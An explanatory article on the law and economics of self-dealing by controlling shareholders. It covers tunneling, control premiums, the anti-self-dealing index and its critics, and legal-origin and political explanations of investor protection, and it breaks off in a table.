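# Legal protections against self-dealing by corporate insiders

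## Self-dealing and the points at which law can stop it

Self-dealing is the use of control over a company for private gain at the other owners' expense. Theft is the crudest form, but self-dealing more often looks like an ordinary contract. The company buys trucks, makes a loan or hires a manager, and the person who decided that it should sign the contract is also the other party to it. Company law, securities law and criminal law all contain rules against self-dealing, and economists have tried for the past few decades to measure how well those rules work.

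### Who controls a company, and what the others own

Shareholders own a company in proportion to their shares. Each share carries a claim on the profits and, normally, a vote. The shareholders elect a board of directors, which appoints the managers who run the business, so whoever commands most of the votes at the shareholders' meeting indirectly decides what the company does. That person or group is called the controller, and may need far less than half the shares if the rest are scattered among thousands of people who never vote. The other shareholders, apart from the controller's allies, are minority shareholders, even if they have put up most of the money. They are entitled to a fraction of whatever profit is left for all owners, but the controller can outvote them. They can sell their shares, but only at a price that already allows for what buyers expect the controller to take.

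*Corporate Governance, Economic Entrenchment and Growth* (Morck, Wolfenzon and Yeung, 2004) reports that large corporations around the world usually have a controlling owner, most often a very wealthy family. Outside the United States and Britain, such families commonly use pyramids. If a family owns 51% of one company, which owns 51% of a second, the family controls the second company but has a claim on only 26% of its profits. Shares with extra votes create the same gap between control and profits more directly. *How Are Shareholder Rights Evolving*, by Londero, draws on the latest OECD survey of corporate governance rules and reports that 60% of countries allowed such shares in 2024, up from 44% in 2020. It also reports that the three largest shareholders hold over half the equity in nearly half of the world's listed companies.

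The problem begins when a shareholder's share of the votes exceeds their share of the profits. In a study of eight East Asian countries that Claessens and Laeven (2006) reprint in *A Reader in International Corporate Finance*, companies were worth more when the largest shareholder had a larger claim on profits, and less when that shareholder's share of the votes exceeded that claim.

Economists use the term tunneling for all the ways a controller can move value out of a company, whether or not the law forbids them. A controller can sell the company an asset for too much, or buy one from it for too little. He can borrow from it on terms no bank would offer. If two of his companies trade regularly, he can set the transfer price, which is the price related companies charge each other, in his own favor. Chicago Booth's *The Value of Control* gives the example of Russian oil companies whose insiders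 sold part of the oil to their own firms below the market price. A controller can also have the company issue him new shares at a low price, which reduces the other shareholders' stakes, or pay him and his relatives generous salaries. He can also keep for himself a business opportunity that he was offered only because he runs the company.

Dyck and Zingales (2002) judge in *Private Benefits of Control* that outright theft is rare compared with these subtler methods. Competent economists can honestly disagree about the fair price of an asset, so a small deviation from it is nearly impossible to prove in court, even though it can add up to a great deal of money on a large volume of trade.

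### Mr James and the trucks

In *The law and economics of self-dealing*, Djankov, La Porta and colleagues (2008) asked law firms around the world about a hypothetical deal that illustrates the incentives for self-dealing, and used the answers to build an index of national laws. In the deal, Mr James owns 60% of Buyer, a publicly traded food manufacturer, and 90% of Seller, a chain of hardware stores. Seller has closed many of its stores and has idle trucks. James proposes that Buyer purchase the trucks for cash equal to a tenth of Buyer's assets, and he argues that Buyer needs them to expand its distribution.

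Suppose Buyer pays $100 more than the trucks are worth. James's stake in Buyer loses $60 and his stake in Seller gains $90, which leaves him $30 ahead. Buyer's minority shareholders lose $40, and Seller's minority shareholders gain the other $10.

In general, if the controller owns a fraction *a* of the paying company and a fraction *b* of the receiving one, each dollar of overpayment changes his wealth by *b* − *a*, so he gains whenever his share of the receiving company is larger. If the stakes were equal, he would have no reason to care about the price, and if they were reversed, he would want Seller to sell the trucks for too little. This also explains the appeal of pyramids, since a family that owns 26% of one company and all of another gains 74 cents from every dollar it shifts from the first to the second.

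James would accept some waste, such as fees or trucks that Buyer cannot use, as long as more than $67 of the $100 reaches Seller. His 90% share of $67 is about $60, which is what he loses through his stake in Buyer. Self-dealing can therefore reduce total wealth as well as redistribute it.

Such transfers are harder to trace in real accounts. Bertrand, Mehta and Mullainathan studied what happened in Indian business groups when one company's earnings unexpectedly rose or fell. If controllers tunnel, part of a windfall in a company where they own little should turn up in companies where they own a lot. The researchers found a significant amount of tunneling, much of it through items outside the companies' ordinary operations.

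The truck deal could still benefit both companies at the right price, since Seller has trucks it does not need and Buyer may need trucks. A related-party transaction is a deal between a company and its controller, directors, managers, their relatives or firms they own. Such deals may be fair or unfair, and fair and unfair ones look alike from the outside. Djankov and colleagues suggest this is probably why no country they know of bans them outright.

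Practically every country regulates self-dealing. Without regulation, a founder is still tempted to cheat after he has sold shares and has the money, and a mere promise not to cheat does not bind him. Investors who expect cheating will pay less for the shares. This is an argument for leaving self-dealing unregulated, because the founder bears the cost in advance and so has a motive to behave. But since investors cannot rely on a founder's promise, honest founders have to sell at the same low price as dishonest ones, or not sell at all.

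### What control is worth

Controllers do not disclose what they take from a company. Dyck and Zingales point out that outside shareholders could claim back any value they could prove in court, so what the controller manages to keep is mostly what nobody can verify. Economists therefore look instead at the price of control. When a controlling stake changes hands, the buyer often pays more per share than the market price. The market price reflects what an ordinary shareholder expects to receive, and the difference, called the block premium, reflects what only a controller receives.

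In January 1999 the Ofer brothers bought 53% of Israel Corporation from the Eisenberg family at 508 shekels a share. After the announcement the shares traded at 363. The brothers had paid 40% over the market for 53% of the company, so control was worth about 21% of the value of all the shares. Dyck and Zingales did this calculation for 393 sales in 39 countries between 1990 and 2000, in the published version of their study (2004), which Claessens and Laeven reprint. The average across countries was 14%. Some of the results, as a percentage of the value of all shares:

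| Country | Sales | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 11 | 65 | 49 |
| Czech Republic | 6 | 58 | 35 |
| Italy | 8 | 37 | 16 |
| Israel | 9 | 27 | 21 |
| Poland | 4 | 13 | 12 |
| Germany | 17 | 10 | 11 |
| United States | 46 | 1 | 2 |
| United Kingdom | 41 | 1 | 0 |
| Japan | 21 | −4 | −1 |

The small number of sales in some countries is one reason to be cautious about these averages. Austria's 38% is based on two deals, and Italy's average is more than double its median. Values can be negative because the holder of control ties up a fortune in one company and may be blamed if it fails. In Japan, most of the sales were of new shares issued by companies in distress.

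Bargaining also distorts the measure. If the company will be worth more to all shareholders under its new controller, and the seller of the block does not get the full value of that improvement, the premium understates private benefits by α(1 − λ)(*Y*<sub>b</sub> − *Y*<sub>s</sub>). Here α is the fraction of the company's shares in the block, λ is the seller's bargaining power on a scale from 0 to 1, and *Y*<sub>b</sub> − *Y*<sub>s</sub> is the gain in ordinary share value under the buyer. With the average block of 37% and an average gain of 6%, the error is at most about 2.2 percentage points, which is large relative to the premium in the United States but very small relative to the premium in Brazil.

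Other gaps in this measure are harder to close. The premium leaves out the pleasure a family gets from running its own firm, because a buyer won't pay for that. The sample omits a third of the deals, and 82% of those in the Czech Republic, because the parties never disclosed the terms. In Britain, a buyer who reaches a 30% stake must offer every other shareholder the same price, so the British figure comes only from smaller blocks. *Quantifying private benefits of control from a structural model of block trades* gives another reason to doubt the measure. It links premiums and discounts to the holder's ability to fight a tender offer (a public bid to all shareholders) and reports that controllers also create value.

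Dyck and Zingales found that the share prices of 115 acquiring companies barely moved when the purchases became public, which is evidence against the rival explanation that buyers of control simply overpay. Changes of law within one country provide better evidence. In 1997 Brazil abolished several protections for minority shareholders, including their right to sell at the controller's price when control changed hands, and its securities regulator later restored them. The average premium was 53% before the change, 119% while the protections were gone and 37% afterwards. In 1998 Italy made it easier for minority shareholders to sue managers, and the average premium there fell from 47% to 6%. These averages come from only eleven Brazilian sales and eight Italian ones, so the exact figures are uncertain, but each time premiums rose when protection was weakened and fell when it was strengthened.

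Low control premiums were associated with high newspaper readership and corporate tax compliance as well as with law. These two factors had the strongest association in the combined statistical test, though with only 39 countries the study does not claim to have settled the ranking. The tax result makes sense because a government that taxes profits is in effect a minority shareholder in every company, Chicago Booth notes. Unlike a small investor, it can afford to pursue a case that costs more than it recovers in order to deter others.

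These prices are also a generation old. *International private benefits of control* (Nguyen and Liu, 2011) repeated the exercise for 1999 to 2007 and found that private benefits had fallen significantly and were still lower where investor protection was stronger.

### Where the law can step in

An ex ante rule, one that applies before Buyer signs anything, can require James to reveal that he owns most of Seller and Buyer to publish the price and the reasons for it. Small shareholders may never read the document, but Djankov and colleagues think disclosure may work through other people, such as journalists who criticize a bad deal or a large outside investor with enough at stake to object. The law can also require an independent expert to report on what the trucks are worth.

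The law can next require approval, but how well this protects shareholders depends on who gives it. Buyer's chief executive is James's son, James and two directors he chose hold three of the five board seats, and James has 60% of the votes at the shareholders' meeting. He therefore controls approval by the chief executive, the board or the shareholders as a whole, and only a vote limited to shareholders with no stake in the other side would take the decision away from him. Londero reports that 87% of jurisdictions required board approval for significant related-party transactions in 2024, up from 54% in 2014, and that 83% required interested parties to abstain, up from 30%. If only James abstained on Buyer's board, his two appointees would still have as many votes as the other two directors.

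After the deal, a shareholder can sue, usually for breach of fiduciary duty, the obligation of someone who manages other people's property to act for their benefit rather than his own. Directors owe this duty to their company, and some legal systems extend it to controlling shareholders. Its main parts are care, which means paying proper attention, and loyalty, which means not profiting at the company's expense. Because the duty is general, it covers schemes that legislators did not anticipate. What a plaintiff must prove differs greatly between countries. Some require only proof that the deal was unfair or involved a conflict of interest, while others require proof of negligence or bad faith, which is far harder to establish without the right to demand documents and question witnesses.

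Another obstacle is that the overpayment harmed Buyer, so the claim belongs to Buyer, which is unlikely to sue the man who controls it. A shareholder can get around this by bringing a derivative suit on the company's behalf, but any money recovered goes to the company. A shareholder who owns 1% of Buyer and wins back $100 is therefore $1 richer, before paying any legal costs the law leaves to the plaintiff.

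Even a successful suit may not deter James. If the court cancels the sale, he is back where he began. If it orders him to pay Buyer $100, he recovers $60 of that through his shares in Buyer, so the order costs him $40. Because he gains $30 from the deal, the prospect of damages deters him only if he thinks his chance of losing in court is above 75%, leaving legal costs aside.

None of a fine paid to the state returns to James through his shares, and he alone serves a prison term. Public enforcement by regulators and prosecutors can therefore deter him even when the odds of being caught are much lower. It also does not depend on a shareholder having the time and money to sue. However, it requires officials who are willing to investigate, and a fine does not compensate Buyer. According to Djankov and colleagues, the offense ranges across countries from a breach of the duties of care and loyalty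 to a criminal intent to make unlawful profits. Intent is hard to prove if James insists he thought the trucks were a bargain.

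## The anti-self-dealing index and stock market development

Djankov and colleagues described Mr James's truck deal to members of Lex Mundi, an international association of law firms, and asked what local law required as of May 2003. Firms in 102 countries sent complete answers, together with the relevant statutes, precedents and listing rules. The researchers converted the answers into numbers and asked the lawyers to check them. Lawyers in 72 countries, which accounted for 99.3% of the world's stock market value, confirmed the results.

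In every country, James obtains every approval and makes every disclosure that the law requires, but no others, and he votes for the deal if the law lets him. The resulting score, the anti-self-dealing index, measures how hard it is for a controller to enrich himself legally. It does not cover concealed frauds such as those at Enron and Parmalat, which every country punishes harshly.

### How the answers become a score

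The index runs from 0 to 1 and is the plain average of two halves, one for ex ante rules and one for what shareholders can do after the deal:

- Ex ante half = ½ × (vote by disinterested shareholders + advance disclosure)
- Ex post half = ½ × (disclosure in periodic reports + ease of proving wrongdoing)

The vote scores 1 if shareholders with no stake in the other side must approve the deal, and 0 otherwise. Advance disclosure is the average of three scores, for what Buyer must tell its shareholders, what James must reveal, and whether an independent expert or auditor must first give a favorable review. The score for Buyer's disclosure includes a third of a point each for James's stake in Buyer, his stake in Seller, and the terms of the deal with the reasons for the price. Ease of proving wrongdoing is the average of five scores. They cover whether a holder of 10% of the shares can sue on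 Buyer's behalf, how easily a court can cancel the deal, hold James liable, and hold those who approved the deal liable, and how much evidence a plaintiff can get.

Because the index is an average of averages, its items have very different weights. The yes-or-no item on the shareholder vote accounts for a quarter of a country's final score, while the right to sue accounts for a twentieth. The researchers offer no theory for these weights, but they got similar results when they rebuilt the index with principal components, a statistical method that derives the weights from how the items vary together across countries.

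### Britain, Italy and Delaware

The 2005 draft of the study lists the scores by country. For the United States, the researchers coded the law of Delaware, where more than half of American public companies are incorporated.

| | Britain | Italy | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote by disinterested shareholders | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Advance disclosure by Buyer | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Advance disclosure by James | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
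| Independent review | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ex ante half | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.33 |
| Disclosure in periodic reports | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Right to sue for Buyer | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cancelling the deal | 0.33 | 0 | 1 |
| Holding James liable | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Holding the approvers liable | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Access to evidence | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Ex post half | 0.85 | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| Index | 0.93 | 0.39 | 0.65 |

The draft's totals add up only if the two liability rows count as one item. The published version recoded some answers, which moved Britain from fifth place to third and Italy from 42nd to 35th.

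Britain relies on stopping bad deals before they happen. Buyer's board and its shareholders must both approve the purchase, and James may not vote at the shareholders' meeting. Before the meeting, every shareholder receives a circular in which the disinterested directors state that the deal is fair and reasonable. The directors must base this statement on the advice of an independent adviser acceptable to the listing authority. Once the shareholders have approved the deal, a court is unlikely to interfere unless someone withheld important information.

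In Italy, the disinterested directors approve the deal, although they owe their seats to James. He must disclose his interest to the other directors and the internal auditor, and abstain from the decision. Buyer must publish the terms within fifteen days of the decision. Shareholders with 5% of the shares can sue, but they will probably lose. A court will generally not cancel a deal that disinterested directors approved with full disclosure, and James is not liable if he abstained. The shareholders can still sue the directors who approved the deal, but they must prove negligence. They cannot search for evidence, because they must identify each document they request by details such as its title, author and date.

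Delaware allows Buyer's board to approve the purchase with James taking part. But a shareholder who then sues is in a strong position, because the directors must prove that both the bargaining and the price were fair, a test called entire fairness. The United States therefore scores close to the maximum on the ex post half of the index but low on the ex ante half. Britain and the United States both score far above Italy, though they protect shareholders in nearly opposite ways.

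Most countries whose law descends from English common law followed the British pattern. Disinterested shareholders had to approve the deal in 48% of common law countries and 16% of civil law countries. James's son, the chief executive, could approve it alone in a fifth of civil law countries but in no common law country. A court could hold James liable simply because the deal was unfair in 52% of common law countries and 6% of civil law countries. The index averaged 0.66 in common law countries and 0.35 in civil law countries. Singapore scored 1.00 and Ecuador 0.08.

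Rich countries did not reliably score higher than poor ones. In the draft, Ghana scored 0.73 with an income of $254 a head, and Luxembourg scored 0.25 with an income of $44,831.

### What went with a high score

If fear of cheating keeps share prices low and keeps founders from selling, countries with stronger protection should have larger stock markets, more listed companies, more new share offerings and lower block premiums. Djankov and colleagues tested this with cross-country regressions, which estimate how much an outcome differs between countries with different scores, holding income per head and the general efficiency of the courts equal. They used the number of days it takes to collect on a bounced check in court as a proxy for that efficiency.

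The table shows how each outcome changed with a rise of two standard deviations in each half of the index, which is a large difference between countries. A dash means the effect was not distinguishable from zero.

| Outcome | Average | Ex ante half | Ex post half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock market value, % of GDP | 59 | +32 points | +34 points |
| Median block premium, % | 11 | −9 points | −10 points |
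| Listed companies per million people | 28 | – | +67% |
| New share offerings, % of GDP | 3.0 | +1.7 points | +1.8 points |
| Stake of the three largest shareholders, % | 47 | – | −9 points |

The same rise in the whole index was associated with 51% more listed companies and with share offerings larger by 2.0% of GDP. The index was not reliably linked to ownership concentration.

The estimated effects are large but imprecise. For stock market value, the coefficient on the whole index is 83.7, with a standard error of 33.1. The average index scores of civil law and common law countries differ by 0.31, which corresponds to a difference in market value of about 26% of GDP, with a 95% confidence interval of about 6% to 46%. The results for block premiums are based on 39 countries, and those for share offerings and ownership on 49.

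Switzerland fits the pattern worst. Its law was friendly to insiders, with a draft score of 0.27, yet its stock market was worth 249% of GDP. The researchers suggest that they may have missed some legal protection there, the Swiss may protect shareholders by means other than law, or the enormous sums managed by Swiss banks may have inflated share prices. Hong Kong is an outlier at the high end of the index, with a score of 0.96 and a market worth 361% of GDP. Capping the most extreme values at both ends left the findings broadly unchanged.

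### Fines and prison

The researchers built a separate index for public enforcement. A country gets a quarter of a point for each of four sanctions: fines and prison terms for James, and fines and prison terms for those who approved the deal. They also recorded the longest prison term James could face if he hid his interest and his son signed the contract without asking anyone. That term averaged 4.6 years, and 86% of countries provided for a prison term.

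Neither measure of criminal sanctions was associated with a larger stock market, more listed companies or more share offerings. Countries with more sanctions on the books had somewhat higher block premiums, but the statistical evidence for this link is weak. The results changed little when the sample was split into rich and poor countries, a rough way to separate those that enforce their criminal law from those that do not. The one exception was that ownership was less concentrated in poor countries with longer prison terms for hidden deals.

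The null result concerns maximum penalties in statute books, and Djankov and colleagues had no data on how often countries imposed them. A controller who knows that no prosecutor will act can ignore a ten-year sentence. Djankov and colleagues call their conclusion narrow for that reason and say that public enforcement may matter in other situations. The result therefore does not contradict the argument that a fine deters James more than damages do, which depends on somebody collecting the fine.

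### The older index and its errors

The truck case was a second attempt. In 1998 La Porta, Lopez-de-Silanes and Shleifer, with Robert Vishny, had published the anti-director rights index, which gave 49 countries one point for each of six shareholder rights:

- voting by mail
- voting without first depositing one's shares, which prevents their sale for some days
- electing some directors through cumulative voting (putting all one's votes on one candidate) or proportional representation
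- challenging or leaving the company over oppressive decisions
- having first call on newly issued shares
- calling a special meeting with 10% of the shares or less

"The Law and Economics of Self-Dealing" reported that common law countries scored higher on the anti-self-dealing index, and that countries with high scores tended to have larger stock markets and less concentrated ownership. More than a hundred published papers later used the index.

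Holger Spamann, a legal scholar at Harvard, suspected that the coding was unreliable. For *'Law and Finance' Revisited* (2008), he again collected data on the law of 46 of the countries as it stood at the start of 1997. Local lawyers answered his questions, and he checked their answers against the legal texts. He published the evidence in a 197-page appendix with 15 pages of coding rules. The original team had used no lawyers and had taken most of its data from secondary sources such as accountants' country guides.

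Many of the errors were inconsistencies. In both Finland and the United States, shareholders had cumulative voting only if a company's charter provided for it, yet Finland had scored 0 and the United States 1. Austria and Germany had almost identical provisions on new shares, yet Austria had scored 1 and Germany 0. Every country except Mexico and Pakistan gave shareholders some remedy against fundamental changes they objected to, but the original index credited only 24 of them.

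Spamann corrected 33 of the 46 scores. His scores had a correlation of 0.53 with the old ones, and the United States fell from the highest score in the sample to the lowest. With the corrected scores, common law countries no longer reliably scored higher, and the links with market size and ownership disappeared. In three of his six regressions on market size, the effect was negative. A well-known finding that weak shareholder protection had deepened the Asian financial crisis of 1997 also did not hold up. The finding that countries with stronger investor rights steered capital more efficiently toward growing industries did. The peer-reviewed version, Spamann's *The "Antidirector Rights Index" Revisited* (2010), reports the same number of corrections and the same correlation.

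Djankov and colleagues had seen an early draft of this critique and replied in their 2008 study. They accepted that the old index was ad hoc and partly miscoded, and published a revised one for 72 countries. They stopped giving credit for rights that companies could choose to adopt, which are more common in common law countries, because they wanted to bias the test against their own theory. Common law countries still scored higher than French civil law countries (4.19 versus 2.91), and higher scores were still associated with larger markets, though no longer with lower block premiums. They concluded that the anti-self-dealing index was the better measure. When they included both indexes in the same regression, the anti-self-dealing index was still associated with market value and block premiums, while the revised index was still associated only with the number of listed companies.

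Spamann replied that most of the remaining difference between his scores and theirs came from new definitions. Under the revised rule on depositing shares, a country loses its point only if its statute expressly lets companies demand a deposit. A country keeps its point if its statute lets companies write whatever they like into their charters, although the effect is the same. The revised rule on oppression depends on whether shareholders can challenge decisions that are "unfair, prejudicial, oppressive, or abusive". English courts have at times read such words so narrowly that they were nearly useless to shareholders of public companies.

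That objection also applies to the anti-self-dealing index, since its scores for cancelling the deal and holding James liable depend on the same vague words. Djankov and colleagues had lawyers confirm every country's coding, but they published no coding rules that would let someone else repeat it. Their own recoding between the draft and the final version offers some reassurance, because it moved the main result, the coefficient for stock market value, only from 79 to 84. Spamann accepts that the index is strongly correlated with market size, but he found no link between it and ownership concentration or the depth of the Asian crisis.

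### Which came first, the law or the market

A correlation between law and stock markets could arise because good law lets markets grow, or because a country with many shareholders has many voters and investors who want protection. Spamann does not settle which explanation holds for the anti-self-dealing index, writing that such rules perhaps "matter for, or are encouraged by" stock market development. An earlier version of his paper, *On the Insignificance and/or Endogeneity* (2006), raised the same concern about the revised anti-director index, where the surviving results came from the components most likely to be a product of the market.

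"The Law and Economics of Self-Dealing" measures the law as of May 2003, but its data on block premiums date from 1990 to 2000, on share offerings from 1996 to 2000, and on market values from 1999 to 2003. This gap would not matter if company law never changed, and Spamann, who coded six shareholder rights for both 1997 and 2005, found that they changed very little. But if a country tightened its rules after a stock market boom, its data would count as evidence that strict rules cause booms.

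Djankov and colleagues tried to deal with reverse causation by using legal origin as an instrument, meaning something that affects the suspected cause and can affect the outcome only through it. Stock markets in the 1990s could not have caused a country to inherit English law, so the part of a country's index score predicted by its legal origin cannot be a product of its stock market. English legal origin raised the predicted score by 0.31. When the researchers used only the predicted part, the estimated effect on market value rose from 84 to 144, and the links with block premiums, listed companies and share offerings remained.

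But they also explain that the method may fail here because English law brought with it a whole legal system, including other company law and the law on selling securities to the public, which may also affect stock markets. The estimated effect of self-dealing rules would then include the effects of these other laws. That could explain the higher estimate, but so could other things, such as errors in the index that had weakened the original estimate. The researchers write that "there is no good solution to this problem." As a partial remedy, they combined the anti-self-dealing index with the revised anti-director index and two measures of securities law into a single score for shareholder protection, and repeated the analysis. The combined score predicted every outcome except ownership concentration. This supports the claim that shareholder law in general matters, but it provides little evidence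 about self-dealing rules in particular, and it doesn't rule out effects of legal origin that have nothing to do with shareholders.

The study rules out rival explanations less well than its main results suggest. After the researchers added a score for how much a company must disclose when it first sells shares to the public, the anti-self-dealing index was no longer statistically significant for any of the five outcomes. The two measures overlap so much that 49 countries may be too few to separate their effects.

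Tax compliance, which Dyck and Zingales had linked to low control premiums, was another rival explanation. When the regressions included a survey score for tax evasion, the anti-self-dealing index remained linked only to block premiums. The researchers argued that people who think a country's companies are badly run probably also think its taxpayers cheat, so the survey may partly measure corporate governance. They then tried three more objective measures: the size of the informal economy, deposits held abroad and assets in Swiss banks. Fourteen of the fifteen results for these measures were insignificant. Newspaper readership, the other factor from Dyck and Zingales, did not displace the index as an explanation.

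Following the same countries over time is a stronger test than comparing different countries at one moment, because a country's history and culture stay roughly fixed while its law changes. On a small scale, control premiums in Italy and Brazil moved with changes in the law. Legal scholars have since coded shareholder law year by year for a panel of countries, and early results for 1995 to 2005 showed no lasting effect of legal change on the size of stock markets. A decade may be too short for an effect to appear, especially when the law changes slowly. Bank, Cheffins and Wells (2013) studied a longer period in *Law and History by Numbers*, applying the anti-director index to the history of American corporate law. They recommend using such numbers with care.

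### Written law and actual practice

The index assumes that James does only what the law requires, but real controlling shareholders often do more. French law required a shareholder vote on deals like his but exempted those on "normal" terms. The researchers therefore assumed that the chief executive approves the truck purchase alone, and they gave France a 0 for the vote. In practice, French companies almost always held the vote, because a court could cancel a harmful deal made without one. The score therefore understates the protection that French minority shareholders could expect.

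Britain's score, by contrast, is too high. It received full marks for the right to sue because shareholders could sue in principle, although dissenting shareholders had great difficulty getting a case before a court. The researchers say that a different coding would not change their results. They also control for the speed of the courts, measured by the time it takes to collect on a bounced check, but that is a poor guide to whether a judge can tell if a price for trucks is fair or is willing to rule against a powerful family.

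In *Does the Strength of Investor Protection Laws Predict Capital Market Development?*, published on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Nitzan Shilon of Peking University argues that the strength of the law can also be a poor guide to how well investors are protected. He compares Israel and the United States, which he treats as sharing a common law background. Israel holds directors to stricter duties, caps some executives' pay and forbids shares with unequal votes. Yet American stock markets are far more developed relative to the country's size, and share ownership is much less concentrated. Shilon credits activist shareholders, stock exchange rules and the effect of bad governance on share prices, and warns that heavy regulation can drive companies off the exchange.

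The truck study's draft data point the same way. Israel scored 0.71 and the United States 0.65, yet the Israeli market was worth 53% of GDP and the American market 142%. However, neither this pair nor Switzerland can overturn an average across 72 countries. Shilon is also mainly arguing against the papers of the 1990s, and his disagreement with the later study is partly about labels, since he counts the rules of private stock exchanges as market protection, while Djankov and colleagues counted listing rules as law.

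Based on their results, Djankov and colleagues recommended combining full public disclosure of large conflicted deals with a vote of the disinterested shareholders. The law would have to set a minimum deal size so that shareholders of a family's many companies would not have to vote on routine business. In the 2005 draft, they saw no reason why this would not suit countries at any level of development, but in the published version they recommended it for rich and middle-income countries.

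### The World Bank's version

The World Bank, where Djankov worked, adapted the truck case for *Doing Business*, its yearly ranking of countries by how easy their rules made it to run a company. The investor protection score was originally the average of three ratings, each out of ten, for disclosure, the liability of directors and the ease of shareholder suits. This gave governments a reason to amend their company law, because a better statute could raise a country's rank even if its courts never applied it.

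The bank suspended the report in 2020 after finding irregularities in the data for several countries, and ended it in September 2021. Its replacement, *Business Ready*, first appeared in October 2024 and covered 50 economies. It rates rules, how they work in practice, and public services. Protection of minority investors is not one of its ten topics, so the World Bank no longer updates the scores for James's deal.

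## Legal origin and politics as explanations of strong investor protection

Common law countries score much higher than civil law countries on the anti-self-dealing index, and scholars disagree about why. Some attribute the gap to the legal system each country inherited, usually through conquest or colonization. Others attribute it to twentieth-century elections, wars and lobbying, especially in Western Europe. If politics explains the gap, reformers may have more scope to close it, because a country's colonial history is fixed.

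### Law spread by conquest

In *Law and Finance* (1998), La Porta, Lopez-de-Silanes and colleagues observed that few countries wrote their commercial law from scratch. Most took it from England, France, Germany or Scandinavia, often by force. British colonies received English law whether or not their people wanted to protect small shareholders, so the researchers treated legal family as an outside cause of what came later. They classified each country by the first laws it adopted and ignored later revisions. Japan therefore counts as German, even though the American occupation rewrote some of its company law after the Second World War.

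In *The Economic Consequences of Legal Origins*, La Porta, Lopez-de-Silanes and Shleifer (2008) explained why the legal family should matter. They describe a legal origin as a style of controlling economic life. Common law governments tend to support private bargains and leave disputes to the courts, while civil law governments are more willing to replace those bargains with their own decisions. Every state has to limit both private disorder, such as fraud, and its own abuses of power. In their account, English law guards more against abuses by the state and French law more against disorder.

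The usual account of how English and French law diverged starts in the seventeenth century. English judges sided with property owners against the Crown, won lifetime appointments in 1701 and kept the power to make law through their decisions. French judges, many of whom had bought their offices from the king, ended up on the losing side of the Revolution, and Napoleon wanted them to apply his codes mechanically. Other historians date the split to the twelfth and thirteenth centuries, when England developed jury trials and the French Crown adopted the inquisitorial procedure of the Roman Church. La Porta and colleagues' argument fits either history, since English judges end up more independent in both.

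The legal scholar John Henry Merryman added that French courts soon began to interpret the codes with some freedom, but that France exported the codes without this practice. Judges in the countries that copied France applied the codes literally.

A controller can complete every formal step of a deal and still overpay himself. Where directors owe a broad duty of loyalty, a judge can condemn the deal because it is unfair. John Coffee, an American law professor, has called this the smell test of the common law. A judge who can only check whether the insiders followed the rules may have no grounds to object. Luca Enriques found that Italian judges let insiders take from investors as long as they followed the correct procedure.

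### Evidence for each link in the chain

The theory holds that conquest determined a country's legal family, the family shaped its rules, and the rules shaped its stock market. The evidence is strongest for the link between legal family and rules. La Porta and colleagues report that, across 71 countries, French legal origin lowers a country's anti-self-dealing score by 0.33 when income per head is held equal. French-origin countries also require more steps to open a business, rely more on conscription and have more formal court procedures.

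Such differences in unrelated fields are to be expected if a legal origin is a general style of government. Because of these differences, the researchers advised in 2008 against using legal origin as an instrument, which they had done in the 1990s.

The best evidence that the legal families stay different comes from court procedure. Balas and others scored the formality of procedure in 20 common law and 20 civil law countries from 1950 to 2000, and found that formality barely changed and the two groups did not converge. But procedure is one of the more stable areas of law, and shareholder protection rules have changed much more.

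Changes of law within one country, such as Italy's 1998 reform, provide some of the evidence for the link between rules and markets. Nadia Linciano studied the Italian voting premium, the extra price of a share with full voting rights over one without. The premium declined while a committee under Mario Draghi prepared the reform and dropped by 7% when the law passed, which supports the view that law affects share prices. But Italy and Brazil both changed their protections while remaining civil law countries, so legal origin cannot explain the timing of these changes.

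The evidence for the role of judges is weaker than the history suggests. Most common law countries follow Britain in relying on disclosure and a vote before the deal rather than lawsuits after it. Mark Roe of Harvard Law School adds that legislatures, not judges, wrote many of the rules that protect investors in common law countries.

La Porta and colleagues reply that these statutes grew out of the judge-made law of fiduciary duty, and that the statutes help investors protect themselves instead of dictating outcomes. This is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to refute. If any statute that supports markets counts as evidence for the common law style, it is hard to say what a common law legislature could do to contradict the theory.

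The researchers also found no reliable effect of legal origin on economic growth. From 1960 to 2000, income per head grew about 0.6 percentage points a year more slowly in French-origin countries than in common law countries. But German-origin countries grew faster than either, and the differences shrink after adjusting for years of schooling.

### The bargain between families and unions

The rival explanation is that weak investor protection serves the groups that benefit from it politically. La Porta and colleagues, who reject this explanation, combine several versions of it into one account. In this account, after hyperinflation, depression or defeat in war, the families that controlled large companies in continental Europe allied with organized labor. The families got weak rights for minority shareholders, which let them keep the private benefits of control. Workers got secure jobs, and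 both groups got rules that kept out new competitors. The arrangement harmed minority shareholders, workers outside the unions and would-be competitors.

Scholars disagree about the political origins of weak shareholder protection. Roe emphasizes social democracy and the two world wars. He argues that the destruction of capital, especially in the Second World War, radicalized politics and produced laws that favored labor over investors. Marco Pagano and Paolo Volpin (2005) emphasize the voting system. Under proportional representation, parties do best by courting large groups with common interests, such as business owners and employees, who can agree on weak shareholder rights in exchange for job security. In a majoritarian system, a few marginal districts decide the election, and people who live off their investments may be the deciding voters there.

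Raghuram Rajan and Luigi Zingales (2003) put less weight on workers. They argue that established companies and banks oppose open capital markets because such markets finance their rivals. A large company can pay for its growth out of its own profits, so it has little to lose from a weak stock market.

La Porta and colleagues find one part of the bargain implausible. They argue that workers gain nothing when a family drains a company of wealth that the government could have taxed or the workers could have shared. They can see the logic of the Swedish arrangement, in which leading families keep control but norms and regulation stop them from taking from investors. They find it harder to see why unions would accept the large-scale tunneling found in Italy or Belgium. But a union might well accept weak shareholder rights in exchange for job security without wanting anyone to steal.

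Both theories predict weak protection in continental Europe, so evidence from that region does little to show which is right. Their predictions differ for civil law countries with majoritarian elections, for dictatorships, and for a single country over time.

### Political variables in the index studies

Djankov and colleagues tested Pagano and Volpin's prediction on the index. On its own, proportional representation was associated with lower scores, as predicted, but when they added common law to the regression, only common law remained statistically significant. The two variables are correlated (−0.46) because former British colonies often inherited both British law and the British electoral system. The researchers therefore looked at civil law and common law countries separately. Electoral systems vary widely among civil law countries, but proportional representation did not predict the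 score within either group.

La Porta and colleagues repeated the analysis with two more political variables. The table shows how each was associated with the anti-self-dealing index, with income per head held constant.

| Political variable added | Countries | Its effect on the index | Effect of French legal origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71 | | −0.33 |
| Proportional representation | 39 | not significant | −0.30 |
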